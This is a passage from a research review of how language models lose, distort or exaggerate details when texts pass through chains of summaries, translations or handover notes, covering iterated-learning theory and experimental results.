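The wedding guest example shows the same contrast. Suppose the prior has a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 10 guests. If everyone samples from their posterior and reproduces the number with some noise, the chains end up scattered around 50 with a standard deviation of about 11. If everyone stores their best estimate and repeats it exactly, every chain ends at 50. Xu and Griffiths considered the second version unrealistic for people because it allows no variation. It is more plausible for a language model at a temperature near 0, which gives almost the same answer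 every time.

Giving each learner more utterances slows the drift in a chain of samplers but doesn't change where the chain ends up. With maximizers, it can change that too. Chazelle and Wang (2016) proved in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* that a chain can avoid this drift if each generation trains for slightly longer than the one before; otherwise, the learners eventually receive only what they already believed.

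Experiments support the broad prediction. In Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007), *Iterated learning*, each person used the previous person's answers to learn how one quantity depends on another, and the chains converged on the relationships that people are inclined to assume. Simulated neural networks can also strengthen a weak preference. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes work by Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik on quantifiers, which are expressions such as "more than three". That quantifier is monotone because if it is true of some number of goats, it is also true of any larger number, whereas "an even number of" is not monotone. Single networks learned monotone quantifiers somewhat more easily, and over 300 generations of ten networks each, monotone quantifiers emerged from random starting points.

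Griffiths and Kalish note that the usual way of training neural networks can be understood as a search for the most probable hypothesis. If so, chains of trained models should behave more like maximizers. The comparison is loose, because a trained language model still produces varied text, but it is a reason to watch for small biases that grow along the chain.

A rule imposed from outside can keep a chain from ending up where it otherwise would. In an experiment by Kirby, Cornish and Smith, people learned invented words for 27 meanings from the previous participant's answers. *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (Capone, 2026) reanalyzed the data and found that the number of different words fell from 27 to between two and five within ten generations. When the experimenters removed words with more than one meaning from what each learner saw, about 16 different words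 remained.

Real chains also mix members with different expectations. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away* (2021) cites work by Navarro and colleagues in which the members with the strongest biases disproportionately influenced the outcome. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science still treats the behavior of such mixed communities as an open question. A chain that passes a report between models from several developers may therefore not settle at the average of the models' expectations.

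### Loss by chance

Rare content can disappear even if nobody expects anything. Suppose a model has learned the frequency of every event exactly and writes n reports, each with a probability p of mentioning some event. The probability that none of them mentions it is

(1 − p)^n.

This formula gives the 37% chance that a thousand reports never mention the goat. With 5,000 reports the chance is less than 1%, and with a million it is practically zero.

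But the expected frequency does not fall. With 1,000 reports, about 37% of chains will have no mention of the event after one round, 37% will have one and 26% will have two or more, and the average is still one mention per chain.

Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, work through the same process with coin flips. If ten flips give three heads, the next ten flips use a coin with a 30% chance of heads, and so on. The expected number of heads never changes, but every chain eventually reaches ten heads or none and stays there. Because the average stays at three, 30% of the chains end with all heads and 70% with all tails. By the same reasoning, if a thousand chains each begin with one report in a thousand about a goat, about 999 of them will eventually lose the goat, and the other will contain only reports about a goat.

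In a single chain, the goat would probably vanish and more ordinary events take its place, which looks like drift toward the typical even if chance is the cause. Running many chains would help show whether chance is the cause, because chance makes different content dominate in different chains. Chance also changes the balance between common events slowly. With 1,000 reports per generation, the average variety within a chain takes about 690 generations to halve. If garden weddings fell from 25% to 5% of a large sample within ten generations in every chain, chance would be a poor explanation.

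### Sampling that favors the probable

A temperature below 1 does produce a consistent shift. In a hypothetical collection of reports, 70% of the weddings take place in churches, 25% in gardens and 5% in barns. A model learns these shares exactly and writes an unlimited number of new reports at a temperature of 0.8. A second model does the same with the first model's reports. Each generation raises every share to the power 1/0.8 = 1.25, then rescales the shares to total 100%.

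| Generation | Church | Garden | Barn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| 1 | 76.2% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 82.2% | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 87.7% | 11.7% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 92.4% | 7.5% | 0.15% |
| 5 | 95.8% | 4.1% | 0.03% |

The ratio of churches to barns has risen from 14 to about 3,100, even though nothing was forgotten, the samples were unlimited, and the models encoded no expectations beyond the frequencies they had learned.

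The example treats each location as a single choice, but a real model chooses one token at a time, so the wording also matters. Suppose 30% of weddings are outdoors and reporters start describing them with one of three equally common words, while 25% are in a town hall and reporters always start with the same word. At a temperature of 0.8, the town hall becomes more common than the outdoors after one generation, because the model treats each outdoor wording as a separate option with a probability of only 10%. Content that people describe in many ways can therefore become less common even when it is not rare.

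Sampling at low temperature makes whatever is already most common in the data even more common, which may differ from what the model's prior favors. An experimenter could separate the two effects by starting with an unusual collection in which 70% of weddings take place in barns. Repeated low-temperature sampling would increase the share of barns, while a prior learned from ordinary weddings would shift the chain back toward churches.

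The causes can be compared by what they do to rare and typical content, and by whether chains with different beginnings end up alike.

| Cause | Rare content | Typical content | Different beginnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members sample from their beliefs | Approaches the frequency they expect | Approaches the frequency they expect | End alike |
| Members choose the most probable answer | Can fall below the frequency they expect | Can rise above the frequency they expect | Usually end alike |
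| Chance | Disappears from most chains | No change on average | End differently |
| Low temperature and exact learning | Falls in every generation | Rises in every generation | End alike if the same item was most common at the start |

Of these causes, only chance predicts that rare details will be lost without typical ones consistently gaining. Real chains can combine several causes, and evidence from trained models suggests that loss and exaggeration can occur separately. *Bias Amplification* (Wang, 2025) tested GPT-2, a small older language model, on continuing sentences about politics. The model leaned further to the right over successive rounds of training, even when countermeasures reduced model collapse (here, the general degradation that comes from training on model output). Different sets of artificial neurons also seemed to be responsible for the political shift and the collapse.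 A developer who prevents rare content from disappearing may therefore still have to deal with growing bias.

### What a chain cannot recover

Whatever causes the loss, a later member of a chain cannot undo it by working harder on the message. Information theory expresses this through mutual information, written I(X;Y), which is the amount by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. If an original X affects a later text Z only through an intermediate text Y, then

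I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

If each text in a chain is written only from the one before it, no text can contain more information about the original than its predecessor did. This is the data-processing inequality, which Prystawski, Arumugam and Goodman (2025) use to analyze chains in *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning*. For example, if an alarm is equally likely to go off on any day of the week, naming the day conveys about 2.8 bits of information. Once a summary omits the day and everything that hints at it, later texts contain none of that information. A model that writes "on Tuesday" anyway has a one-in-seven chance of being right.

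The inequality limits how much information a text can contain about its source, but a later text can still be more accurate than an earlier one. Suppose nobody gets hurt in 95% of false alarms. If one summary omits the sentence about injuries and a later model adds "no one was hurt", the addition will be correct 95% of the time. The model bases it on what usually happens in false alarms, without any information about whether anyone was hurt in this one.

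A chain that fills in missing details from general knowledge will look faithful when the source is ordinary but will introduce errors when the source is unusual. Tests on ordinary news stories can therefore count correct guesses as preserved details. A fairer test would include stories in which the most likely guess is wrong.

The inequality also assumes that information from the original can reach a later text only through the texts in between. This assumption fails if an agent can reopen its saved history or if a model memorized the article during training.

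Fresh observations can also add information. In Prystawski and colleagues' simulations, each learner in a chain saw one new example of an event with three possible outcomes, updated their estimate of the outcomes' frequencies and passed on a compressed version. After 20 generations, learners who could pass on only two or three bits did worse than those who passed on none. A badly compressed estimate can make the next learner too confident in the wrong frequencies, so they need more examples to correct the error. Increasing capacity beyond about nine bits made almost no difference. A chain can therefore gain knowledge without perfect communication as long as its members keep observing the world, but the members of a strict chain of summaries make no new observations.

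### Do language models behave like these learners?

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, used chains to estimate GPT-4's priors. In one task, they gave the model a man's current age and asked how long he would live. A program then picked a random age between 1 and the predicted lifespan, and the model made a new prediction for a man of that age. The researchers ran 100 chains of 12 steps at a temperature of 1. If GPT-4 acts as a sampler, its final answers should follow its prior for male lifespans.

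The chains settled within two steps in this task and within about a dozen in the others, which included estimating films' box office earnings and the length of poems. The most common answers matched those from earlier experiments with people. The full distributions sometimes differed, most clearly for the length of pharaohs' reigns, which people overestimate because they assume modern lifespans. GPT-4's answers were more realistic, so a model's expectations can be sensible even when they differ from people's.

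This comparison is fairly rough, since the human results were available only as graphs and Zhu and Griffiths compared them by eye. They ran a stricter check with questions about cause and effect, using the prior recovered from the chains to predict separate judgments by GPT-4. For causes that bring about an effect, the predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the model's answers, compared with 0.85 for a uniform prior, which treats all causal strengths as equally likely. For causes that prevent an effect, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, although the typical error was slightly larger with the recovered prior. The chains may well have found GPT-4's expectations, but this check barely distinguishes the recovered prior from the uniform one.

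The most puzzling result came from coin flips. GPT-4 used the outcome of ten flips to predict the number of heads in another 100, and that prediction set the bias of the next coin. The chains ended near all heads or all tails, as human chains had. Taken literally, this means the model expects most coins to be completely one-sided.

Cui and Yu offered a simpler explanation. If the model sees seven heads in ten flips and answers 70, it has used no prior, and chance alone will eventually take the chain to all heads or all tails. They tested this by varying the starting number. If chains ignore the prior, the share that end at all heads should be proportional to the starting share of heads, whereas if they sample from a prior, the starting number should not affect where they end.

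They tested six models from 2024, all at a temperature of 1:

- GPT-4o mini behaved almost exactly as the chance explanation predicts.
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku ended around half heads from every start, and Llama 3.1 70B ended toward the low end.
- GPT-4o nearly always ended at all heads, because it avoided predicting zero heads and so could not get stuck there. Gemma 2 2B showed the opposite pattern.

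On lifespans, every model reached similar answers from different starting points. A model's answers can therefore reflect its expectations on one question and just repeat the observed proportion on another. The results also show why a temperature of 1 does not make a model a sampler in Griffiths and Kalish's sense. If nearly all of the probability for the next token is on "70", sampling produces 70 almost every time.

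Cui and Yu classify a model as a sampler if its chains end in the same place wherever they start, but chains of Griffiths and Kalish's maximizers do too, ending at 95% for language A whichever language the first learner spoke. Varying the start can show that a model has expectations, but not whether the chain will reproduce or exaggerate them. To find that out, researchers would need to measure the expectations separately, for example by asking the model the same question many times without any data, and compare them with the end of the chain.

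These tasks are also simpler than retelling. The model gives a single number, and a program uses it to generate the next evidence. In a summary chain, the model writes the entire message its successor sees. The results support the idea that models have stable expectations about familiar quantities more strongly than they support any prediction about stories.

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, apply the theory to models that generate examples for other models to learn from. They predict that an initial bias, whether useful or harmful, will grow over enough rounds, and that developers can influence the outcome by filtering the examples passed between rounds. In their experiments, they supplied the examples in prompts, so the models' parameters never changed. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) extends the approach to models that train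 on their predecessors' text for ten generations. It also divides a model's "prior" into several tendencies, including preferences for frequent wording, for simple patterns and for text that is coherent from one word to the next. These tendencies may change a text at different rates or in different directions, so a chain of trained models may not move toward a single typical text.

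## Which details disappear when models pass summaries to one another?

Unlike copying, summarizing requires choosing what to leave out. In their library chains, Ghafouri and Ferrara left that choice to the model, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, without telling it which parts of the article were important. They ran the 100-step chain 100 times, so they could count how often each detail reached the end.

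### What happened to the library article

The article is ordinary local news. Riverside will spend $4.7 million renovating three public libraries after a 6–3 city council vote. The library director praises the plan, while councilman Robert Tran expects delays and cost overruns. In a survey, 62% of residents are in favor, 27% are against and 11% are undecided.

After 100 steps, an average of 8.8 of the 26 tracked details remained. About two thirds disappeared within the first 20 steps, and the number remaining hardly changed after that. If the model had kept losing details at the same proportional rate as in those first 20 steps, an average of only about 0.1 details would have remained after 100. Allport and Postman's chains of six or seven people were too short to show such a plateau clearly. The text shrank from 195 words to about 50.

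| Kind of detail | Number tracked | Share left after 100 steps | Steps until half had gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 1 | 100% | more than 100 |
| Organization | 1 | 50% | more than 100 |
| Sum of money, quantities | 4 | over 50% | more than 100 |
| Dates | 4 | 35% | 7 to 57 |
| Vote count | 1 | 30% | 7 to 57 |
| People's names | 3 | 25–50% | 7 to 57 |
| Percentages, claims, hedges, quotes, duration | 12 | under 25% | 1 to 3 |

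The table ranks 26 particular phrases, and another article could produce a different order. The surviving place name in the second column is "Riverside", the city that the whole article is about. The organization is the City Council, which about half of the chains still mentioned at the end.

Ghafouri and Ferrara also suggest that the chains make statements sound more certain, because hedges disappear while the statements they qualified often remain. The two hedges they counted were Tran's view that the budget was "likely to increase" and the statement that the mayor had "acknowledged concerns". Hedges and claims both had a half-life of one step, so the count doesn't distinguish cautious statements that became firm from those that disappeared entirely.

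At the end of each chain, the researchers asked the model to share the information with a human reader. The average number of details barely changed, going from 8.7 to 8.8, as expected from the data-processing inequality.

### Details that survive with a new meaning

Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that the chains delete information without replacing it. The texts' shorter length and their similarity to the original, which stayed at about 0.78 on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, support this. But the paper prints only one final version of the library article, the one human readers later saw, and it contains at least two changes that are not deletions.

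The original gave the start of construction as January, without a year, and the final text has "January 2024". Since the work should end in September 2026, the project now lasts two years and eight months, instead of the two years given in the original. The stated length was dropped along the way. It may have looked redundant beside the dates, but it would have exposed the error.

The 40% figure also changed meaning. Tran had mentioned a parks project from 2019 that went 40% over budget, but in the final text the library project faces "potential budget overruns of up to 40%". A researcher who checked only whether "40%" was still in the text would miss this error. The final text also omits Tran's name and turns his warning about the schedule into a "high probability" of delays.

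A second printed example fits the idea of deletion even less, because the text grew from 37 words to 60. The original was a post by someone who was leaving a company after five years to take a job in Seattle. The final version adds that the person wants to live in one of three named areas, close to the light rail, and it changes March 15 from the last day at the old job to the first day at the new one. Perhaps the post was so short that the model expanded it instead of shortening it. These are single examples, and the paper does not report how common such additions were.

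Translation chains produce similar changes. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate English texts into another language and back, 100 times in a row. In one news item, slabs fell off a lorry and wrecked a car worth £50,000. In the version after ten rounds through Thai, a bus was fined $50,000. In the version after 100 rounds, a small car received $50,000 in compensation because a rock had hit it. The lorry, its driver and the slabs had disappeared, and the number remained but no longer referred to the car's value.

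Counting details and checking facts therefore measure different things, and both are needed to show what a chain does to a text. Mohamed and colleagues split each text into single claims and had another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, check every claim against the original. A text that omitted half of the article but got the rest right would score perfectly. Ghafouri and Ferrara's method has the opposite weakness, because it can count a figure as preserved even when the figure now describes the wrong project.

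### What readers learned from the final text

Ghafouri and Ferrara recruited about 200 people online for each kind of text. Some read the original, and others read a version that had passed through the chain and then been rewritten for humans. On the library article, readers of the original correctly answered an average of 3.24 of four factual questions (81%), compared with 1.69 (42%) for readers of the final text.

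Two of the four questions account for the difference, because the chain removed their answers. The final text mentions neither Tran nor the 35 new jobs, and only 1% and 2% of its readers got those questions right. The text does include the project's cost and the level of public support, and 78% and 88% of readers answered those questions correctly. The average is 83%, so readers remembered the details in their text about as well as the other group did.

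The question about Tran was who had called the timeline unrealistic, and the printed questionnaire lists three names with no option for "not provided". Random guesses would have been right about a third of the time. Since almost nobody was right, most readers probably chose Mayor Elena Vasquez, the only person still named in the final text. If so, losing the detail led them to believe something false, rather than just leaving them uninformed.

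Readers rated the final text lower on whether it gave enough information (2.86 against 3.49 on a seven-point scale), but their support for the project was about the same.

People found transmitted texts more credible, a result the paper emphasizes in its abstract. It comes from two short passages about artificial sweeteners, whose credibility ratings rose by 0.6 and 0.9 points on a seven-point scale. One original hedged nearly every phrase and the other called its claims irrefutable, so almost any rewriting would have made them sound more reasonable. The result is therefore weak evidence about ordinary prose.

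### Arguments that share a text

A detail may also disappear because something else in the text seems more important. To test this, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote one text about allowing apartment buildings in neighborhoods of single-family homes, and another about whether a university should host a controversial speaker. Each contained two strong arguments and two weak ones. A strong argument is one that readily comes to mind and seems relevant. In the text about the speaker, the strong arguments were about free speech and physical safety, and the weak ones were about educational value and the university's reputation. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman had tested the distinction between strong and weak arguments with people on similar issues. Ghafouri and Ferrara checked the ranking of the arguments in their own texts with a language model, not with people.

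Each full text went through 100 chains, and each argument also went through 100 chains by itself. The researchers listed eight key phrases for every argument and counted how many remained at the end. When the arguments shared a text, the strong ones kept 25% of their phrases and the weak ones 14%. By themselves, strong and weak arguments kept about the same share. Sharing a text lowered the share kept by an average of 15 percentage points for weak arguments and 3 for strong ones. The environmental case for apartments fell from 34% to 14%, for example, while the free speech argument rose from 18% to 27%. Whether an argument was for or against the proposal made almost no difference.

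This suggests that a weak argument disappears mainly when a better one is available. The evidence is weaker than the total of 1,000 chains makes it seem, because there were only eight arguments and the difference between losing 15 points and losing 3 was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

The scoring also favors the strong arguments. The list for free speech counts both "free expression" and "expression", and the list for safety counts both "physical safety" and "safety", so naming either argument once scores two phrases out of eight, while naming educational value or reputation scores one. The final campus text that readers saw does little more than name the four arguments as the pillars of a "framework". By the published list, it scores 25% for each strong argument and 12.5% for each weak one, very close to the overall averages of 25% and 14%. Yet all four arguments survived equally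 well in this text, as labels without any reasoning.

People who read that text rated it much less fair to both sides than the original (4.46 against 6.46 on a seven-point scale), even though it still names both sides. They were about as willing to host the speaker as people who read the original, but less confident in their opinion.

### Is "rare" the right word for what disappeared?

The hedges, quotations and percentages that the chains lost are not rare in the sense of infrequent, since they are among the most common things in a newspaper. The phrase "likely to increase" must appear far more often in a model's training text than a sum of $4.7 million for three libraries, yet the chains tended to keep the sum and drop the phrase.

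The final text for readers includes the survey's 62% in favor but omits the 27% against and the 11% undecided. All three percentages come from the same sentence, and none is a more common number than the others. The model presumably kept the first because it is the survey's main result, and a human editor with room for one figure would probably have done the same.

"Peripheral" describes the lost details better, though what counts as peripheral depends on the reader. Tran's objection is peripheral to the news that a city will renovate its libraries, but central for a resident deciding whether to support the plan. The instruction did not specify what the next agent would need, and the model seems to have kept what one would put in a headline and a brief progress report.

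The library article cannot show whether models drop unfamiliar details first, because it contains none. Testing that would require many articles with matched pairs of expected and surprising details, like those in the stereotype experiments with people. The 100 runs show how much the model's choices vary by chance when it starts from the same text, but not whether it tends to drop quotations from other articles. News articles also tend to put their main points first, as this one does, so the model may have kept details because they appeared early rather than because of their type.

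Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, which is that the book summaries, film scripts and news they used may not contain the rare information found in specialized fields. So neither study tested the kind of content people usually have in mind when they worry that AI will lose rare details.

### Telling the model to keep everything

A different instruction can prevent nearly all of the loss. For *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) wrote short task handover briefs, each containing twelve invented facts, such as who was responsible for something, a quantity or a prohibition. Each brief passed through six copies of a model in turn, and every copy had to reissue it in full. With a strong model, at least 97.3% of the facts were still correct after six steps in each of the five message formats tested. The model lost no facts when the instructions also told it to convey every one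 and keep names, numbers and codes unchanged.

A program generated the facts by filling in templates, so they were as arbitrary as Robert Tran's name, and no model could have guessed them from general knowledge. A capable model can evidently carry improbable details through several steps when its task is to preserve them, even while doing some other work. In one version of the experiment, each copy first had to decide which item was most urgent, and this changed the results by less than two percentage points.

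The library chains' much greater length does not explain the difference, because half of the percentages, claims, hedges, quotes and durations were gone within three steps. Those categories make up 12 of the 26 tracked details, so the chains had by then lost at least 23% of the details, compared with less than 3% after six steps in Zeng's experiment. Zeng argues that a chain loses most of its content only if the model is weak or has to transform the material instead of passing it on. That fits both results, although the two experiments also used different models and texts. Every fact matters in a handover brief, whereas an article contains sentences that most readers could do without.

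Weak models lose facts even when they are told to keep them. With a small model of 1.5 billion parameters, between 61% and 82% of the facts survived six steps, depending on the format. The model had trouble sorting the brief under six fixed headings, and a fifth of the facts were wrong or missing after the first step. After that step, these messages lost only another 4.7 percentage points, while messages in free prose lost 21.8. Fixed headings seem to help preserve facts in later copies by giving each one a set place.

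In three of the five formats, the small model also kept more of the exact wording than of the meaning. It still included the right names and numbers but apparently attached some of them to the wrong facts, as it did with the 40% and the £50,000.

Models that copy details faithfully also copy mistakes. Zeng replaced one person's name with a wrong one halfway through the chain, and the wrong name survived the last three steps in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format. An invented year like "2024" would probably survive just as well once it was in the message.

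*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), a review of social experiments with language models, includes a test in which only the instruction changed. The researchers sent 20 texts through chains of 15 agents, five times each, using an old OpenAI model, GPT-3.5. They told the agents to relay the message "as accurately as possible", just to relay it (the neutral instruction), or to be as inaccurate as possible. Similarity to the original fell significantly faster with the neutral instruction than with the request for accuracy. The neutral chains did not differ significantly from those meant to be inaccurate.

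The last comparison had a p-value of 0.079, too close to the usual threshold of 0.05 to show that the two kinds of chain were alike. *The PIMMUR Principles* treats the neutral chains as the model's natural behavior and the accurate ones as a product of the prompt. But "relay the message" is also a prompt, and a model can't retell something without one. Allport and Postman told their participants to be accurate, so the accurate chains are the better match for their rumor experiments. The test measured only overall similarity, so it doesn't show which details the instruction protected.

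Mohamed and colleagues compared three translation prompts on 30 news articles, using Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model. The strictest prompt, which forbade the model to add, omit or modify any detail, preserved the facts best. But in separate chains where small models had to rephrase a text while keeping its full meaning, accuracy was still falling after 100 rounds, so a careful prompt slows the loss of accuracy in models of this size but doesn't stop it.

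Accuracy also depends on how well the model handles the language. When Llama translated news through Thai, accuracy fell more than four times as fast as through French. Mohamed and colleagues suspect the models were trained on much less Thai. In the most demanding chains, which went through French, Thai, Chinese and German in every round, only about 5% of the claims in the text still matched the original after ten rounds.

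### Temperature and repetition

Lower temperatures made the translation chains more faithful. Mohamed and colleagues had Llama repeatedly translate text into French and back at five temperatures. At temperatures close to zero, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed level, while at a temperature of 1 it kept falling throughout.

A low temperature drove barn weddings out of a collection of reports, but it can help preserve details in translation because the translating model has the source in its prompt. The most probable next word is then usually the one the source supports, even if it is a strange one. Suppose a model has a 98% chance of copying a figure correctly at each step and a 2% chance of writing one particular wrong figure. At a temperature of 1, only 13% of chains would get through 100 steps without an error. At 0.5, the chance of copying correctly rises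 to 99.96% per step, and 96% of chains would get through.

A low temperature could either preserve or remove details in a summary chain. It should help the model accurately copy the details it includes, but it also makes its choice of details more uniform. If the model would mention Tran in 40% of its summaries at a temperature of 1, it might mention him in almost none at a temperature near zero. Ghafouri and Ferrara did not vary the temperature, so their results do not show which effect is larger.

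Some chains soon stop producing new sentences. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models rephrase single sentences repeatedly. With greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most probable next token, the same input nearly always gives the same output, so once a sentence recurs, the chain repeats everything that followed it. Most chains soon reached a sentence that the model left unchanged or began to alternate between a few versions. For instance, Qwen 2.5 7B turned "We begin with a prologue" into "We start with a prologue" and then back again. Llama dropped the word "we" in the first round and never restored it, and it switched between a story that "commences" with a prologue and a narrative that "begins" with one.

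Chains that sample their words at random keep varying for much longer. Geng and colleagues ran GPT-4o mini for 500 rounds at a temperature of 0.7, and between 66% and 76% of the chains, depending on the source of the sentences, were still producing new ones in the last 50 rounds. The researchers counted any difference in wording as a new sentence, so these chains may have been rewording the same content.

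A chain can also settle into a loop without moving toward anything typical. For example, two chains that start from different sentences can settle into different loops without becoming alike.

### Going back to the source

In all of these chains, each model saw only the latest message. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested what happens when the writer of a summary can consult the full record. The study used 56 small text games with hidden rules. Eight agents took turns, each playing one attempt and leaving a note of at most 300 characters for the next. For comparison, a single agent played eight attempts and remembered all of them. The rules of every game fit into 300 characters, so a note could in principle contain them all.

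All six models that Liu tested learned less in the chain. After eight attempts, the chain did about as well as the single agent had after four. Agents that received the complete record of earlier attempts did as well as the single agent, so changing players was not the problem.

Liu then let each writer read the full record but kept the 300-character limit on notes. In the games where the chain had lost the most, this recovered 70% to 82% of the loss. With GPT-6.1 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, the notes contained 47% of the facts about a game instead of 24%. Most of the loss had therefore come from summarizing earlier summaries, and a smaller part from the length limit.

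Liu asked the models writing the notes to record their evidence, revise the note they had received, or list what they had confirmed and ruled out, but these instructions made little difference. Stronger models still lost information, but in harder games.

The contrast with Zeng's briefs probably arises because Zeng's models received finished facts and only had to keep them, whereas Liu's agents had to work the facts out. In one game, the brightness of a lamp shows how the player should set a dial. A player who sees the lamp dim in one attempt has no particular reason to write that down. Comparing several attempts might reveal the connection, but by then the earlier observations have dropped out of the notes. An instruction to pass on what is important cannot protect a detail whose importance nobody has recognized yet. Liu recommends writing each summary of unfinished work from the original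 record, not from the previous summary.

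## Does what survives become more typical or more extreme?

A text can keep its main facts through a chain and still become more confident, calmer or more dramatic. One example isn't enough to tell whether such a change is exaggeration. If a cautious claim becomes firmer, the chain may be pushing all claims toward certainty, or it may be giving them all the same moderate confidence. To tell which, the experimenter also needs to start with overconfident claims, which would become weaker in the second case.

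Perez and colleagues fit a line with slope s to their chains. Texts move toward a default, called the attractor, when s is between 0 and 1, and the differences between them grow when s is above 1. Human messages about risk can follow this second pattern. In simulations by Moussaïd and colleagues, small leanings became more extreme.

### Confidence and scope

Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a short statement about artificial sweeteners and body weight. The most cautious version called the link "speculative", and the most assertive called weight loss "a biological certainty". They ran each version through 100 chains, with the same instruction they used for the library article.

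The versions started between 2.4 and 7.2 on a 0-to-10 scale of assertiveness and ended near 4.4. Their range shrank by 87.5%, from 4.81 points to 0.60. The average gap between the five more cautious and the five more assertive versions fell from 3.06 points to 0.25, so s was about 0.08. This is strong evidence that the texts moved toward a default, because they approached it from both sides.

The three most assertive versions lost 2.27 points on average, while the two most cautious gained 1.70. Ghafouri and Ferrara infer that the model penalizes overclaiming more than excessive caution. But the highest starting score was 2.8 points above the default and the lowest only 2.0 below it, so the assertive texts would also move further if every score shifted toward the default in proportion to its distance from it.

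These results seem to conflict with the library chains, where hedges were among the first details to disappear, a loss Ghafouri and Ferrara called "certainty inflation". However, they counted phrases in the library article without scoring its confidence, and the article contained no wild overstatement for the model to tone down. A habit of dropping words that mark doubt or certainty could explain both results, since removing "perhaps" makes a cautious sentence firmer and removing "undeniably" makes an overconfident one milder. Certainty would then rise only in texts that start below the default. Much of the convergence would also be leveling, since the model could produce it by deletion alone.

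Stating every claim with the same confidence can still mislead readers. Claims with weak evidence sound too certain, claims with strong evidence sound too doubtful, and readers can no longer tell them apart.

Scientific papers tend to state their results cautiously, so summaries may more often strengthen claims than weaken them. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They checked whether the summaries broadened conclusions by dropping a quantity, putting a past result in the present tense, or turning a finding into a recommendation. For example, "the drug reduced pain in 60% of patients" might become "the drug reduces pain" or "doctors should prescribe the drug".

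Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of this kind. The summaries of those abstracts contained them more often:

| Model | Simple request | Request to work step by step | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made three of these four models generalize more, although similar requests had helped in the relay and translation chains. Text can also be shortened without broadening its conclusions. When medical experts summarized full articles, their summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how broadly they generalized, while the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in the experts'. Setting the temperature to 0 instead of 0.7 reduced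 the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

These summaries exaggerate their sources, but they do not show that models make every claim more extreme. Four fifths of the medical abstracts had no broad conclusion, so most summaries could only match their source or be broader. If a model defaults to plain sentences in the present tense, moving toward that default will exaggerate most medical findings. The count also gives a change from "reduced" to "reduces" the same weight as an unsupported recommendation. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the evidence justified the broader claims, and the newest models they tested date from early 2025.

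### Feelings, threats and stereotypes

Emotional intensity did not settle in the middle of the scale. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote five versions of a social media post about leaving a job and moving to a new city, from a flat announcement to one with capital letters and crying. A language model rated each version's intensity from 1 to 7.

| Version | Original | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 2.30 | 1.06 |
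| Mild | 3.16 | 1.83 |
| Moderate | 4.02 | 3.17 |
| Strong | 5.05 | 1.50 |
| Overwhelming | 6.75 | 3.65 |

Even the flat version became flatter, so any default must lie near the bottom of the scale. The strong version ended below the mild one, which a simple pull toward a single value would not produce. The strong post's wording may be responsible, since there was only one post at each level. It combined "thrilled" with "terrified", and its final versions read as slightly negative although the original was positive.

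In another set, each post expressed one of five emotions about the same move. After 100 steps, the rating model still classified 96% of the anxious posts as anxious, 94% of the angry ones as angry and 89% of the joyful ones as joyful. It classified only 32% of the hopeful posts as hopeful, and most of the rest as joyful. Of the disgusted posts, it classified 4% as disgusted, 61% as hopeful and 33% as anxious.

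The rating model had to choose one of the five emotions and could not answer "neutral", so hope was the obvious choice for a post about a new job in Seattle once the disgust was gone. Separate ratings on a scale from 0 to 5 give better evidence that the chains added hope. In the angry posts, hope rose from 0.02 to 1.51, even though nearly all of them remained recognizably angry.

Anger and anxiety changed most after the chain had ended, when Ghafouri and Ferrara asked the model to share the message with a human reader. The share of anxious posts that still read as anxious fell from 96% to 27%, and the share of angry posts that still read as angry fell from 94% to 59%. Most of the posts that changed became hopeful. The same request had barely affected the number of facts in the library article. How cheerful a message becomes therefore depends on whom the model is addressing as well as how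 often the message has been passed on. People also adjust to their audience, like the writers who favored stereotypes they thought their group shared.

Human readers rated the transmitted versions of the posts as less genuine than the originals. The rating fell from 5.25 out of 7 to 3.72 for the low-intensity post, and from 6.02 to 4.74 for the high-intensity post.

An earlier study seems to point the other way. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) gave ChatGPT stories from five experiments with people and asked it to shorten them, usually three times in a row, with five chains per experiment. The share of negative events ChatGPT kept was about 12 percentage points higher than the share of positive ones. The gap was 32 points between social and non-social information, and 52 points between statements about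 threats and other statements, with ChatGPT keeping more of the social information and the threats.

Negative events can survive while the language about them becomes calmer. A summary might keep a theft but omit how frightened the victim was. Acerbi and Stubbersfield measured which information remained, while Ghafouri and Ferrara measured the emotion in the text, so their results do not contradict each other. The two studies also used models about three years apart.

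The threat result may reflect good editing. The text was a report on running shoes, meant for a friend who was thinking of buying them, and one of the threats was that a strap could cause sprained ankles. The friend would want to know about that risk more than about how the shoe was customized.

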